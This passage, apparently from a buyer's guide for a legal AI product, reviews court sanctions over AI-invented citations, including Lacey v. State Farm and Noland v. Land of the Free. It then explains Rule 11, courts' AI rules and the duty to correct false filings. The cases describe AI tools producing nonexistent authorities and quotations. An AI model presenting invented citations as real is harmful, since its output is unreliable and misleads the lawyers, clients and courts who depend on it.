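Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. It had 509 cases by early November 2025, and he was adding several a day, so the total a year later is certainly much higher. Many of the cases involve people without lawyers. The database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it cannot show what share of all filings contain invented material.

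Penalties have grown since *Mata*, in which the court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The later cases also show how the errors get through:

- In *Lacey v. State Farm*, in May 2025, two law firms had to pay about $31,100. A lawyer had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline, and colleagues put its citations into a brief without checking them. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.
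- In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm and removed them from the case. One had added citations from ChatGPT, and the others had not checked them.
- In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were invented.
- In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, in March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations.

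*Lacey* is the most relevant case for a buyer of Astra for Law because the lawyers had used specialist legal products. Each firm could have assumed that the other had checked the citations. Each filing should therefore have one named person responsible for its citations, and whoever passes on a draft should say which checks remain.

Federal courts can punish this under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, without a special AI rule. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The lawyer who signs is responsible for the text, whichever program wrote it. OpenAI's terms in the Carahsoft form also make the customer solely responsible for judging whether an output is accurate.

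Some courts have added their own requirements. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas tells lawyers to review and verify anything AI generates, and individual judges elsewhere require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that a person has checked the work. Other courts have decided the existing rules are enough. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certification requirement in 2023 and dropped it the next year. A lawyer has to look up the local rules and the judge's standing orders for each case, preferably just before filing, because these rules and orders change often.

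If a false citation still ends up in a filing, the lawyer has a duty to correct it. The firm should tell the court and the other side promptly, identify every affected passage, and check the rest of the filing before submitting a replacement.
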